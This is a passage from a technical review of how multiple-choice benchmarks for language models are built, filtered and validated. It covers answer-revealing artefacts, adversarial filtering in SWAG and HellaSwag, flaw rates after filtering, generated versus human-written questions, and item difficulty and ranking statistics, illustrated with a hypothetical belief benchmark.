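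*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that option length strongly affects models that answer questions about images. Making the correct option longer often raised accuracy by 40% to 70%, and making it shorter caused a sharp drop. More advanced models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, were less affected but still did better when the correct option was longer. This shows that models can use a clue even when given the full item, but not how often they do so on ordinary text questions.

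Other evidence suggests that models may make only limited use of such clues. Balepur and colleagues examined models' explanations for complete items and found that the shallow remarks usually came after the model had already solved the question.

The belief benchmark's builders could compare items where the clue points to the key with items where it points elsewhere. Suppose the key is the longest option in 800 of the 1,000 items, and a model answers 95% of those correctly but only 80% of the others. Its published score would be 92%, but the same model would score about 84% if the longest option were the key in only a quarter of the items. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, so the builders should edit some items, as in the Paris example, before attributing the gap to length.

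### A rule for flagging single items

*BenchMarker*, the toolkit whose 19-rule rubric appeared earlier, tries to tell whether models answer each item through a shortcut or through skill. It shows three models only the answer options and has each one choose an answer and guess the question. A judge model then compares each guess with the real question. The toolkit flags an item only if the models choose the correct answer but guess the question wrong, and it settles disagreements among the three by majority vote.

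On TruthfulQA, models picked the correct answer from the options alone on 83% of items, but under the rule the toolkit flagged only 6%. It did not flag the other correct answers because the models had guessed a question close enough to the real one.

To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 271 items by hand. GPT-5, the best of 23 judges, agreed with 82% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.61. A judge that called every item sound would have agreed with 64%. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 84% of a smaller sample, so GPT-5 did about as well as could be expected. But the labels recorded only whether the guessed question matched the real one. They support the judge's comparisons but don't show whether a wrong guess combined with a right answer means that the item has a shortcut.

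Luck could also explain why some items are flagged. Suppose three models all guess the question wrong and choose independently at random among four options. At least two of them will still choose the key on about 16% of the items, and the rule would flag those. With ten options, luck would lead the rule to flag only about 3%. *BenchMarker* flagged 12% of the items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Luck could explain all of the flagged items in MMLU, which has four options, but probably only a small part of those in MMLU-Pro.

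Repeating the test with the options in different orders would help separate real clues from lucky guesses. Ovcharov showed each exam item to Claude Haiku 4.5 in eight random orders. A model that guesses gets an item right in five or more of the eight orders less than 3% of the time, so an item that reaches this threshold probably contains a real clue. Haiku chose the keyed answer all eight times on 1,419 of the 11,990 items, while guessing would produce about 0.2 such items.

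The rule can also miss artefacts, because the toolkit clears any item whose question is easy to guess from the options, even if the key stands out for another reason. The frequent negations in TruthfulQA are an example, although *BenchMarker* and Namjoo and colleagues seem to have used different versions of TruthfulQA. Most items in the belief benchmark would also pass, because "Where does she think it is?" is easy to guess from the options. Its builders would do better to test whether a model can find the key without the story.

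Flagged items did not generally inflate scores. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models correctly answered an average of 73% of the flagged items and 77% of the others, and removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. However, the ten models differed widely in ability, so a small advantage for one of them would probably not have changed the order.

### Repairing the benchmark

The easiest fix is to remove the items that contribute most to a pattern. Namjoo and colleagues removed one TruthfulQA pair at a time and refitted their classifier after each removal. Once the classifier's AUC was low enough, they restored any pairs that would not bring the pattern back. This left 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528.

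Refitting matters because each removal changes which of the remaining items are predictable, as Gururangan and colleagues found with the word "no". The procedure removes pairs until the AUC is low, so a low final AUC is not independent proof of success. The builders also need a test that they did not use to decide what to remove.

Ovcharov removed the exam items that Haiku could answer without seeing the question. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, so by that measure the set was clean. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same items, also without the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. The questions had been public since 2024, but Ovcharov found no sign that the models were simply remembering them. Filtering with Haiku had mostly removed the clues that Haiku could use, so benchmark builders should filter with several strong models and test the result with others.

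They should also compare the result with that of removing items at random. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. Their trained video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. The gap between the two grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The filters had therefore removed the right kind of question, but they also changed the mixture of skills tested, because they took out 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones.

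Rewriting items that give the answer away keeps more of them than deleting them. In one ARC item about a reaction that gives off heat, the correct answer was a car engine and the other options were a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a model chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer picked the correct answer from the options alone. The example shows how rewriting works, but it is only one item.

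Replacing distractors can also introduce a new pattern. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 exam items with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was a true legal statement. The change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score without the question from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Ovcharov considers such a set just as exploitable, because a model could learn to avoid the option that looks best. This would gain little, however, since guessing among the other three options would score about 28%.

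Having a model rewrite the items creates more work for annotators. *BenchMarker* gave three models TruthfulQA items to rewrite, along with a list of each item's writing faults. The share of items with at least two faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten items had a new fault. The protocol already sends revised items back through the full human check, and the builders should repeat the partial-input tests on them too.

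Preventing a pattern is often easier than removing it later. Ovcharov also tested LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams whose four-option questions list several statements and then offer choices such as "i and iii". Without the questions, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, because the options mean nothing without the statements.

The belief benchmark can get a similar guarantee if its builders write four versions of each story, with the same four options in the same order, and make each option correct once. A model given only the question and options then can't average more than 25%. The current pairs allow up to 50%, because only two of the four places are ever correct. The extra versions would also give the coat and the car a role in the story. The builders would still have to test for clues within the stories, and repeat those tests each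 time they removed or rewrote an item.

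## Writing adversarial wrong answers and reading the results

Builders can search finished items for patterns that give the answer away, or choose wrong options that leave few such patterns. An adversarial negative is a wrong option written or selected because it fools a model. In the passport item, "On the kitchen shelf" would qualify if models often chose it.

Adversarial wrong answers can both make a test harder and remove clues. But a model may choose one of these options because it is actually correct, and software that only counts the model's mistakes can't distinguish that from a real mistake.

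### Adversarial filtering step by step

SWAG, the 2018 test that asks how a video caption continues, introduced a method called adversarial filtering. In one of its items, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano. In the real caption she then "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", while a machine-written ending puts her in the crowd, watching dancers. Zellers and colleagues chose the wrong endings in five steps:

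1. A language model writes far more endings than each item needs, and the builders assign nine of them to it.
2. The builders split the items at random, train a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and test it on the other 20%.
3. In the test portion, they look for machine-written endings that the classifier ranks below the real one. They replace two per item with unused candidates that the classifier finds more convincing.
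4. They draw a new random split, train the classifier again, and repeat the replacement until its accuracy stops falling.
5. People read the surviving endings and remove any that are acceptable answers.

Each round splits the items into new training and test sets, which prevents the filter from merely fooling one classifier on one set of items. The goal is a dataset in which training a classifier on some items doesn't help it answer the rest. SWAG's classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and common words, and their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance during filtering.

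The fifth step is essential because the first four favour endings that look real, and some of those make sense. Each worker saw the real ending mixed in with five machine-written ones and picked the best two. Workers rated a third of the machine-written endings "likely". The team kept an item if the worker ranked the real ending first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. They dropped any machine-written ending that the worker placed in the top two. After the first 1,000 items, only one worker read each item, so a careless reading could leave a second correct answer in the test.

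### How BERT solved SWAG and what HellaSwag changed

When SWAG was released in August 2018, the best model scored 59.2%. About two months later, *BERT* (2018) reported 86.3% for its larger model. That was close to the 88% scored by five workers voting together and slightly above the 85.0% scored by the one expert who had taken the test.

Before building HellaSwag, the 2019 successor to SWAG, Zellers and colleagues investigated how BERT had scored so well on SWAG and found that it had largely learned to recognise machine-written text. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored with the whole question.

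The weakness came partly from the classifiers, which were too simple to detect the patterns BERT used, and partly from the generator. When the team repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on endings from SWAG's generator never fell below about 75%, because there were too few convincing endings to choose from. With endings from GPT, a stronger generator released in 2018, accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

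HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, with two-sentence endings. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to make a mistake that people would notice, but they also made the real ending easier for BERT to identify. After filtering, BERT found the real WikiHow ending about 35% of the time when endings were one sentence long, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three.

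Before any human review, people scored 93.5% on the filtered WikiHow items but only 60% on the filtered video captions. Many of the wrong caption endings that BERT had mistaken for correct evidently seemed as good as the correct ones to people too. Over several rounds, workers rated the endings and the team replaced the wrong ones that seemed realistic. The team then kept the 70,000 items on which workers were most likely to choose the correct ending. Human accuracy on the captions rose to 94%, and BERT's accuracy also rose.

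At release, people scored 95.6% on HellaSwag and BERT scored 47.3%. The team had chosen the wrong endings because they fooled BERT, and had kept the items because people agreed on them. Both choices widened the gap, so it is not a neutral comparison between people and machines. It does show that there were many items that people could answer and BERT often could not.

Zellers and colleagues extrapolated that, without better algorithms, a model would need the equivalent of more than 100,000 years of training on one graphics card to match people on HellaSwag. Six years later, in *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) measured a score of 92% for Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model.

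### What a later audit found in HellaSwag

Chizhov and colleagues examined the 10,042 items of HellaSwag's public validation set, which most people use as the test set. They removed the context, leaving little more than the endings, and found that models still chose the same ending about 68% of the time on average. They concluded that HellaSwag does not accurately measure common-sense reasoning.

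The 68% includes wrong answers that stayed the same, and it doesn't mean that models ignore the context when they have it. When Qwen 2.5 32B could compare all four endings, it scored about 70% without the context and 92% with it, so only about 22 points of its score depended on the context. Once it saw the whole question, it correctly answered about five in six of the items it had missed without the context.

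The audit also reports that 85.1% of the items have at least one implausible wrong option and that 8.0% have more than one correct option. A model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made these annotations, and two people checked a sample of 100 items.

The human check does little to support either figure. The two annotators agreed on whether a wrong option was implausible for only 40 of the 100 items, and their Krippendorff's alpha was −0.24, which is worse than chance. The published agreement figures imply that one annotator flagged about 60 more items than the other. Gemini agreed with one annotator on 79% of the items and with the other on 47%. The annotators apparently had different ideas of what "implausible" meant.

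They agreed even less about which other options fitted as well as the key, and their lists of these options overlapped by only 7%. An earlier version of the audit, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the annotator, estimated that 21.1% of items had several correct options, and *BenchMarker* estimates 18%. HellaSwag probably contains many such items, but the estimates are too far apart to say whether they make up a twelfth of the test or a fifth.

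Nonetheless, one would expect the method to produce implausible options. It selected endings that BERT, a classifier from 2018, could not distinguish from the real one. A later model may easily identify such an ending as nonsense, so it can stop being adversarial even though the benchmark has not changed.

### How the cleaned version failed a different test

Chizhov and colleagues also released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of 1,525 items. They removed items with ungrammatical or nonsensical text, more than one good answer, or options of very different lengths. They also removed every item that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the context. On the remaining items, the smaller models scored below chance when they saw only the endings, so GoldenSwag looked much better than HellaSwag.

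Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the options alone, instead of prompting a model, and came to the opposite conclusion. The classifier chose the correct answer on 93% of GoldenSwag's items and 87% of HellaSwag's. The difference may depend partly on the training data, but 93% is far too high for a test that is supposed to require the context.

The two results are compatible. Chizhov and colleagues had removed the clues that their models used when prompted, but in every item a person had still written the key and GPT had written the other three options, a difference that a trained classifier can learn. One of the length rules may even have added a clue, because when lengths differed moderately, it removed an item only if the key was the longest option. The smaller models' low scores were not independent evidence either, since those models had been used to choose which items to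 remove.

GoldenSwag fixed some of the problems it was meant to fix. According to *BenchMarker*, the share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.

### What extra distractors did to MMLU-Pro

A builder can also skip the filtering and ask a model for more wrong answers, as MMLU-Pro's builders did with GPT-4 Turbo. In *BenchMarker*'s tests, ten models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, so the new version was harder.

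Some of the added difficulty came from faulty items. The toolkit found implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU's items and 17% of MMLU-Pro's, and distractors that were also correct in 10% and 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but a model added "does not change" as a distractor. Even a test-taker who understands the physics has to guess which one is marked correct.

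These percentages also come from models' judgements. The best single judge that *BenchMarker* tested agreed with human labels on 82% of the checks in its writing rubric, with a kappa of 0.53. The increase is more reliable than the exact levels, because similar judging errors probably affected both versions.

The larger number of options could explain the increase by itself, so GPT-4 Turbo's distractors weren't necessarily worse than the original ones. An item with nine distractors has three times as many chances to contain a bad one as an item with three. If 7% of the items with three distractors have an implausible one, and every distractor is equally likely to be faulty, about 20% of the items with nine will have one. Similarly, if 10% of the items with three distractors have a second correct answer, about 27% of the items with nine will. Both figures are higher than what *BenchMarker*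 found.

The extra options also make lucky guesses rarer. A model that knew the answers to 72% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 79% with four options and about 75% with ten. That difference accounts for perhaps 4 of the 16 points lost. The additional items with two correct answers would account for up to 6 more if models picked evenly between the two. The rest could reflect better distractors or differences between the two sets of questions. A builder who adds options should therefore check each one separately and stop when the next distractor is more likely to be faulty than useful.

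### Why the items a model misses contain more flaws

Some builders filter whole items instead of single options, keeping only those that a strong model answers incorrectly. As the earlier example with 2,000 drafts showed, this raises the share of flawed items, even if people check the items first. At the 7.3% flaw rate calculated earlier, the belief benchmark has 927 sound items and 73 flawed ones. Suppose a strong model misses 10% of the sound items and 75% of the flawed ones. We would expect roughly 75% if half of the flawed items had a wrong key and the other half had two equally good answers.

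The model misses about 93 sound items and 55 flawed ones, so about 37% of the 148 items it misses are flawed. If a builder kept only the items the model missed, the test would be much harder, but without anyone making a new mistake, its rate of flaws would be five times the original.

The problem gets worse as the filter model improves, because it misses fewer sound items while the flawed ones remain just as hard to get right:

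| Share of sound items the model misses | Sound items missed | Flawed items missed | Flawed share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 371 | 55 | 13% |
| 10% | 93 | 55 | 37% |
| 2% | 19 | 55 | 75% |

The SWAG results fit the first row. The best model at the dataset's release missed about 41% of the items. For 100 of those misses, Zellers and colleagues asked workers to compare the key with the ending the model had chosen. The workers preferred the key 94% of the time, so most of the misses were real mistakes. Repeating this check with a current model on an easy test would probably reveal many more bad keys.

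Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found related evidence in SNLI and MultiNLI, where five people had labelled each sentence pair in the test sets. The five people agreed less on the pairs that remained after filtering, and agreement fell further as the filter model became stronger. The pairs that the filter removed in its first round had consistently high agreement. Low agreement can also mean that a pair is hard, so the result doesn't show how many of the remaining labels were wrong. After filtering, though, comparisons between models depended on the labels that people disputed most.

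Builders should therefore repeat the human check after filtering, because the validation rate from before the filter no longer applies. Suppose new reviewers read the 148 missed items, catch 70% of the flawed ones and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones. About 16 flawed and 88 sound items remain, so nearly 16% of the final test is still flawed.

Even that may be optimistic, since all 55 flawed items had already passed one human check and are likely to contain faults reviewers tend to miss. If the second check caught only 35% of them, about 29% of the remaining items would be flawed. A second check should therefore look for something the first did not. In the belief benchmark, new annotators could try to defend the option the model chose, without knowing whether it is the key. Builders who ask a generator for tricky items need the same precaution, since the automatic checks in *BenchBench*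 rejected adversarial items more than twice as often as standard ones.

### The dispute over fairness

Repeating the human check deals with flawed items, but researchers disagree about whether adversarial selection is fair even when every item is sound. Zellers and colleagues defend it as the only way to keep a test useful. They argue that benchmarks must evolve with models, so when models solve one version, the builders should make another with the best generator and classifier available.

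The HellaSwag paper's main evidence is that items chosen to fool one model were also hard for others. The team used BERT to filter HellaSwag's endings, but a different model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored only 33% on HellaSwag. BERT still scored highest. The team also tested a stronger model on items filtered with a weaker one. The larger version of BERT scored 63% on WikiHow items filtered with the smaller version, which was better than the smaller version did but still far below human accuracy.

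BERT scored highest on HellaSwag, but the method may still have put it at a disadvantage. Its lead over GPT was 5.6 points, down from 8.3 on SWAG. GPT may also have been at a disadvantage because it wrote the wrong endings, and no comparison in the study separates the two effects.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a test made of items that current models fail is not necessarily a good one. Filtering out items that one model answers correctly can remove every item that tests a skill that model has mastered, even if the skill is essential to the task. A later model could then lack that skill without losing any points. It could also rank first by making different mistakes from the first model rather than fewer, because the test no longer contains the items that would expose its mistakes.

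To illustrate the second point, suppose models F and M each answer 900 of 1,000 sound belief items correctly, and 50 of their mistakes are on the same items. If the builders keep only the 100 items that F missed, F scores 0% and M scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. If the builders had filtered with M instead, the scores would be reversed.

Phang and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They used 18 models as filters on four existing tests, two with sentence pairs and two with multiple-choice common-sense questions. Each filter model turned the items into lists of numbers, and many simple classifiers predicted the labels from those numbers. The procedure removed the items most classifiers got right and repeated until few easy ones remained. The researchers then used separately trained copies of all 18 models to measure how well each model did on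 the remaining items.

Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for all models, as defenders of adversarial filtering would expect. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. However, nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter was a copy of itself. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose.

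The rest of the ranking also changed from one filter to another. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this change would happen by chance. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On the two common-sense tests, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Filtering therefore makes a ranking least reliable when it leaves all the models scoring close to chance.

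The study found a similar pattern in ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds, which targeted RoBERTa-Large, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below that. This evidence is more limited because only two of the models in the study had been targets for human writers.

The two sides are partly discussing different methods. SWAG and HellaSwag filtered the wrong answers to each question, while Phang and colleagues filtered whole items. Replacing a wrong answer leaves the situation in the question unchanged, so it is less likely to remove a skill from the test. The unfair penalty probably applies to both methods, since the builders use one model's mistakes to decide what goes into the test. The models in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and most were small and trained for each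 task, so the size of the penalty for current models is unknown.

The experiments support the claims that adversarial selection keeps tests hard and that it is unfair to the filter model. A builder can use the method and limit what the scores are used for. For the belief benchmark, this would mean filtering with several models from different developers and leaving those models out of the published ranking, or at least marking their scores. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining filters would spread the penalty but note that it would not reduce the share of disputed items. The builders should also publish scores on a random sample of unfiltered items, which would show whether a model had lost a skill that the filtered set no longer tests.

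### What a right or wrong answer shows

Suppose a model reads the passport story and answers "On the kitchen shelf". If the item is sound, the mistake is informative because that option represents a specific error, which is tracking where the passport is and ignoring what Ilse knows. The paired story, in which she sees the move, helps to confirm this. A model that always gives the passport's real location will answer that version correctly, while a careless one will make mistakes on both.

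A distractor that survived an automatic filter is harder to interpret, since the builders know that it fooled a classifier but not why. If a model chooses it over the answer in the key, they need to read the item before calling this a failure of reasoning, because on a set with a flaw rate of 37%, the mistake may well be in the key.

A model's failure rate on a filtered set is also weak evidence of how often it would fail elsewhere. F scored 90% on the full set but 0% on the items the builders selected from its mistakes. Likewise, BERT's 47.3% on HellaSwag does not mean that it misunderstood more than half of ordinary situations. A low score supports only the narrower conclusion that some sound items of this kind are easy for people but not for the model, and even this requires human answers to the same items.

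A model can answer correctly without reasoning if something else distinguishes the correct answer from the distractors. On HellaSwag, for example, a model can often succeed by choosing the ending that a person wrote. In the belief benchmark, a correct answer is better evidence of reasoning if a classifier trained on partial items scores near chance and the model also answers the paired story correctly.

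The strength of the evidence also depends on how often current models still choose the distractors. If models from two years ago chose "On the kitchen shelf" but no current model does, choosing the drawer no longer separates a strong model from an average one. If comparable models still choose the shelf and people agree that the drawer is correct, a model that regularly avoids the shelf has probably overcome that particular error. It may still make other mistakes about beliefs that none of the distractors represent.

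## Checking that valid items are hard enough and rank models correctly

Valid items without giveaway patterns can still be too easy to distinguish between the leading models. Builders can check for this by testing models on both the new items and comparable items that people wrote.

### Recreating two reading tests with GPT-4 Turbo

Gill and colleagues made this comparison with CondaQA and DROP, two human-written sets of questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests understanding of negation. For example, one passage says that adult manatees lack premolars, and the question is whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, with questions that require steps such as counting, sorting or subtracting.

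The team had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions for passages from both tests. After each promising change to the prompt, one team member judged 16 questions against the original guidelines. The instructions written for crowdworkers did not work well, so the team wrote new prompts and added filters. The model wrote eight questions per passage, further model calls checked them against a list of rules, and the software kept the first question that passed.

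| Version of the prompt | CondaQA questions valid | DROP questions valid |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' instructions | 25% | 63% |
| New prompt | 38% | 25% |
| New prompt with filters | 81% | 44% |
| The same, with examples of types of reasoning | 38% | 75% |
| The same, with a filter for outside knowledge | Not tried | 100% |
| Best version, larger sample | 72.8% of 114 | 88.7% of 115 |

The examples of reasoning types greatly improved the DROP questions but made the CondaQA questions much worse, so a prompt that works for one skill may fail for another. The DROP score also did not stay perfect. A prompt whose questions are valid 88.7% of the time will still produce 16 valid ones in a row about 15% of the time, and trying several prompts makes such a lucky run more likely. Builders therefore need to check a larger, fresh sample after choosing a prompt. The team also had the model edit passages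 and questions to make contrast sets, and 65% to 98% of the edits were valid, depending on their type.

### What 16 researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students to imagine that they were creating the tests. These raters saw a human-written and a generated question in random order, chose the one that fitted the specification better, and marked any that were invalid. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

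| | CondaQA (31 pairs) | DROP (32 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the generated question | 11 | 8 |
| Preferred the human-written question | 10 | 6 |
| Found both equally good | 5 | 17 |
| Found both equally bad | 5 | 1 |
| Raters judged the generated question valid | 20 | 26 |
| Raters judged the human-written question valid | 18 | 25 |
| Team member judged the generated question valid | 24 | 27 |

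The preference for generated questions is small enough to be chance. Counting only pairs where both the rater and the team member accepted the generated question favours the model, because it drops pairs with a weak generated question but keeps pairs with a weak human-written one. Among those pairs, the preference looks much stronger, at 8 to 3 and 7 to 1. For edits, raters preferred the generated paraphrases by 10 to 6, but they preferred the human-written version by 11 to 6 when the edit added a reasoning step to a DROP question.

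A more serious problem is that, in small samples, the team member and the raters agreed no better than chance about which questions were valid. Of 31 generated CondaQA questions, the team member accepted 24 and the raters accepted 20. Both accepted 15, and about 15.5 would be expected if their judgements were unrelated. For DROP, both accepted 22, and chance would give 21.9. The final rates of 72.8% and 88.7% come from the same team member's judgement, so another judge might have accepted quite different questions.

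Gill and colleagues think that raters liked the generated items because these were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely, while human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely. For a passage about an American football game, a person wrote the question "How many more yards was the last touchdown than the first?" GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about how many touchdowns one player scored. Both questions fit the specification, but the human-written one requires finding the first and last touchdowns and subtracting one distance from the other.

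### How much easier the generated questions were

To compare difficulty, the team kept the generated questions that the team member had accepted and that at least two of three paid annotators had answered the same way. This left 59 CondaQA questions and 66 DROP questions. Five models answered these questions and human-written ones from the original tests. The DROP score gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the answer key.

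| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, although Llama's gain on CondaQA was negligible. Llama was also the main exception on a stricter CondaQA measure, which required correct answers for all four versions of a passage. It scored 51.2 with the human-written material and 36.4 with the generated material. When the team asked about each version in a separate conversation, the two scores were almost the same (27.9 and 27.3).

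The DROP gap probably overstates how much easier the generated questions were, because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The team checked whether a high share of numerical answers explained the sample's difficulty and concluded that it did not.

The CondaQA sample was more typical. On human-written questions, o3-mini scored 72.4 both in the sample and on the full development set, so its gain of 10.7 points is better evidence. But the standard error of a score on 59 questions is about 5 points. Requiring annotators to agree may also have removed some hard generated questions, and the team did not apply this filter to the human-written ones.

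On DROP, the generated and human-written sets ranked the five models in the same order. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.30. Gill and colleagues therefore conclude that generated tests cannot reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

That conclusion is too strong, because the five models' scores on the generated questions differed by only about five answers. Using separate conversations changed the order again, with GPT-4o rising from last to second on the human-written questions and Qwen from last to first on the generated ones. The experiment does show that a small generated test can fail to rank models of similar ability.

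### What later studies found

Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo write valid questions more often, at least according to other models. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), models tried to find faults in each other's questions. All 44 questions from each of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro passed, compared with 37 of 44 from GPT-4o. *CHIMERA* (2026) reports that two model judges rated maths and physics problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above human-curated ones. These results concern apparent quality, which may not reflect difficulty, since Gill and colleagues' raters also approved of questions that turned out to be easier.

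Studies disagree about how hard generated questions are. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each of four document collections, and the systems consistently did better on these than on questions written by people. One retrieved passage was often enough to answer a generated question, while the human questions, some of them from real users, tended to be vaguer and to need more passages.

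*YourBench*, by contrast, found that its generated versions of seven MMLU subjects were harder for models than the originals. Some of the extra difficulty may come from flawed items, since in a separate check annotators judged only about 85% of the questions the software generated from other documents to be valid.

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) compared 13 generators using passages from 12 existing question sets. The results depended heavily on the generator. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on questions from GPT-4.1 mini, perhaps because these were very long and included details that helped with the answer. In CondaQA, however, the generated questions were easier than the human-written ones despite being shorter (18 words on average, compared with 27), so length is a poor guide to difficulty.

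These studies also compared how human-written and generated questions rank models. In the table, 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Comparison | Generator | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, CondaQA | GPT-4 Turbo | −0.30 |
| Gill and colleagues, DROP | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 |
| *YourBench*, average over seven subjects | Several models | 1.00 |
| Majurski and Matuszek, multiple choice | Five models together | 0.91 |
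| Majurski and Matuszek, open-ended | Five models together | 0.61 |
| Majurski and Matuszek, part of MMLU-Pro | gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 |

The results vary more than the averages suggest. When *YourBench* treated each model's score in each subject as a separate data point, the correlation fell to 0.30, partly because the subjects' relative difficulty differed between the generated and original questions. When one model generated all the questions, Majurski and Matuszek's multiple-choice correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.92. GPT-4.1 reached 0.80 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.89, so a stronger generator did not guarantee a better ranking. A language model had also lightly rewritten most of the human questions and added wrong options, which may have made the human and generated questions more alike.

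Agreement also depends on what the test compares. Van Elburg and colleagues found that generated questions ranked four retrieval settings much as human-written questions did. When they compared five language models instead, several correlations were low or negative.

Recent generators still have this problem. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 built cheaper substitutes for two expensive tests of software and computer work. Six of the ten substitutes made the differences between models' scores too small. One, by DeepSeek V4 Pro, made them too large and had a negative rank correlation with the original test. The substitutes were least reliable for models their builders had not seen during construction, so a builder should hold back some models for the final check.

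### Measuring difficulty and discrimination

Suppose the belief benchmark's builders have people write 300 items to the same specification, put them through the same checks and filters as G's items, and give both sets to six models. These scores are invented:

| Model | 300 human-written items | 1,000 generated items |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 96% |
| B | 79% | 97% |
| C | 76% | 98% |
| D | 61% | 90% |
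| E | 48% | 81% |
| F | 35% | 70% |

On average, models score about 25 percentage points higher on the generated items. These items still separate models D, E and F, but models A, B and C score within two points of each other and have almost no room to improve. The benchmark would work for comparing weak models but would compare strong ones poorly.

To find out which items cause this, the builders can use two statistics from educational testing, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies to AI benchmarks:

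difficulty index = total score on the item / highest possible total

discrimination = correlation between the score on the item and the score on all the other items

Confusingly, a high difficulty index means an easy item. Discrimination is the measure that Zheng and colleagues used to compare generators. Leaving the item itself out of the second score prevents it from correlating with itself. Applied to five possible items from the belief benchmark, the statistics look like this:

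| Models that answer correctly | Difficulty index | Discrimination | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.00 | Undefined | Replace most items like this |
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.82 | Keep |
| C only | 0.17 | 0.41 | Confirm the key, then keep |
| A, D, E | 0.50 | 0.03 | Look for ambiguity |
| D, E, F | 0.50 | −0.82 | Check the key first |

Six models are far too few to judge single items. If three models answer an item correctly and luck alone decides which three, they will be D, E and F one time in 20. The 2026 paper used 66 models for MMLU and 72 for MMLU-Pro. It found that many MMLU-Pro items were easy for the newer models and that some had poor discrimination even though experts had reviewed them. With fewer models, builders can use the statistics to choose which items people should reread, but should not delete items automatically.

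An item can have high discrimination without testing the right skill. If most of the benchmark's items can be solved with a shortcut, models that use the shortcut will have high total scores, and those items will show high discrimination.

### Measuring whether rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the models on two tests:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. In the invented scores, A falls from first to third, C rises from third to first, and the other ranks don't change. The sum of the squared differences is 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77.

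Two random rankings of six models would agree at least this well about 5% of the time. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that even with ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance at the 5% level.

The correlation also doesn't show where the orders disagree. Six models form 15 pairs, and the two tests rank 12 of them the same way. The other three are the pairs among A, B and C, the best models, so someone choosing between any two of those would get opposite answers from the two tests.

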